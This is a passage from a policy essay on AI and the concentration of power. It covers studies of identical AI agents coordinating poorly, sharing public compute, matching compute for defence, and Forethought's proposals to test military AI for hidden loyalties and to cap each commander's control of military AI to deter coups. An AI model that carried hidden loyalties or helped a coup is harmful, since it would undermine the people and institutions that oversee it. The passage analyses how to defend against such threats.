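Another difficulty is that copies of the same model tend to make the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 minutes to 95, although any one agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Ten thousand groups that ask the same model where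 to look for corruption may all examine the same contract.

A trivial difference between copies of a model is sometimes enough to make them take on different jobs. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete. Giving each agent a different number raised the average number of jobs completed from 6.0 to 7.25 with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 with Gemini, but made no difference with Haiku. A citizens' group could divide its work more reliably by giving each member a different set of files.

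### Sharing compute as well as models

If access to the same model isn't enough, governments could also share compute. The companies that signed the July open letter on open weights asked for more compute for start-ups and researchers. A public programme could buy inference or run its own chips, and the benefit would depend heavily on who receives the compute.

A budget of $1 billion a year, divided among 330 million Americans, would give each person about $3, less than the cost of reading one 200-page file with Fable 5.2. Divided among 100 independent bodies, such as audit offices, newspapers and legal aid groups, it would give each of them $10 million, enough to read 2.8 million such files. These bodies can also assign the work, which unorganised citizens would struggle to do.

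The contest formula suggests matching the opponent's spending in direct contests. If a prosecutor spends $1,000 on compute and a public defender spends $100, the defender wins 9% of otherwise even cases when m is 1. A rule that gives the defence as much compute as the prosecution would raise this to 50%. The rule would cost little in most cases, and it would keep working as models improve because it sets the ratio between the two sides' compute rather than a fixed amount.

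Forethought proposes sharing capabilities with several independent bodies so that no small group has powerful AI to itself. It also wants developers to disclose how they use their compute, and governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. A legislature with its own experts and the same model as the executive could test a military AI system for hidden loyalties, if it also had access to that system. It would need far fewer instances than the executive's million, because it would be checking one set of weights.

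A government that pays for public compute could cut off recipients who scrutinize it, such as a newspaper that embarrasses it. Having several funders, or setting budgets by law years in advance, would make this harder. Recipients would also need a legal right to see government records, since $10 million of compute is of little use to an auditor who can't get them.

Another approach is to limit what the largest actors may do with their compute. Chip ownership is concentrated, so regulators would have relatively few companies to monitor. But Patel warns that governments could abuse broad AI regulation, because terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are vague enough for leaders to interpret however they want. A government could use licences for large computing jobs to punish companies that refuse to help with surveillance. He would rather ban specific destructive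 uses and restrict what the government itself may do with AI. Narrow rules are harder to abuse, though they may miss dangers nobody foresaw.

Forethought's most specific limit is that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The limit would have to be low, because a small part of an army can be enough for a coup. Suppose a coup requires control of 10% of a country's military AI, and no commander may direct more than 2%. A commander plotting a coup would then have to recruit four others. If each has a 20% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that someone reports it is 59%. With a limit of 1%, the plotter needs nine others, and the chance rises to 87%.

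These numbers apply only if the commanders are people who decide independently and nobody has authority over them. A limit on commanders doesn't bind a president who can give orders directly to every commander's systems, so the rule would need to require several people to approve such orders. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while trying to seize power, but expects some to be harder to remove, including terms of service that the software enforces and oversight that doesn't depend on the leader's consent.
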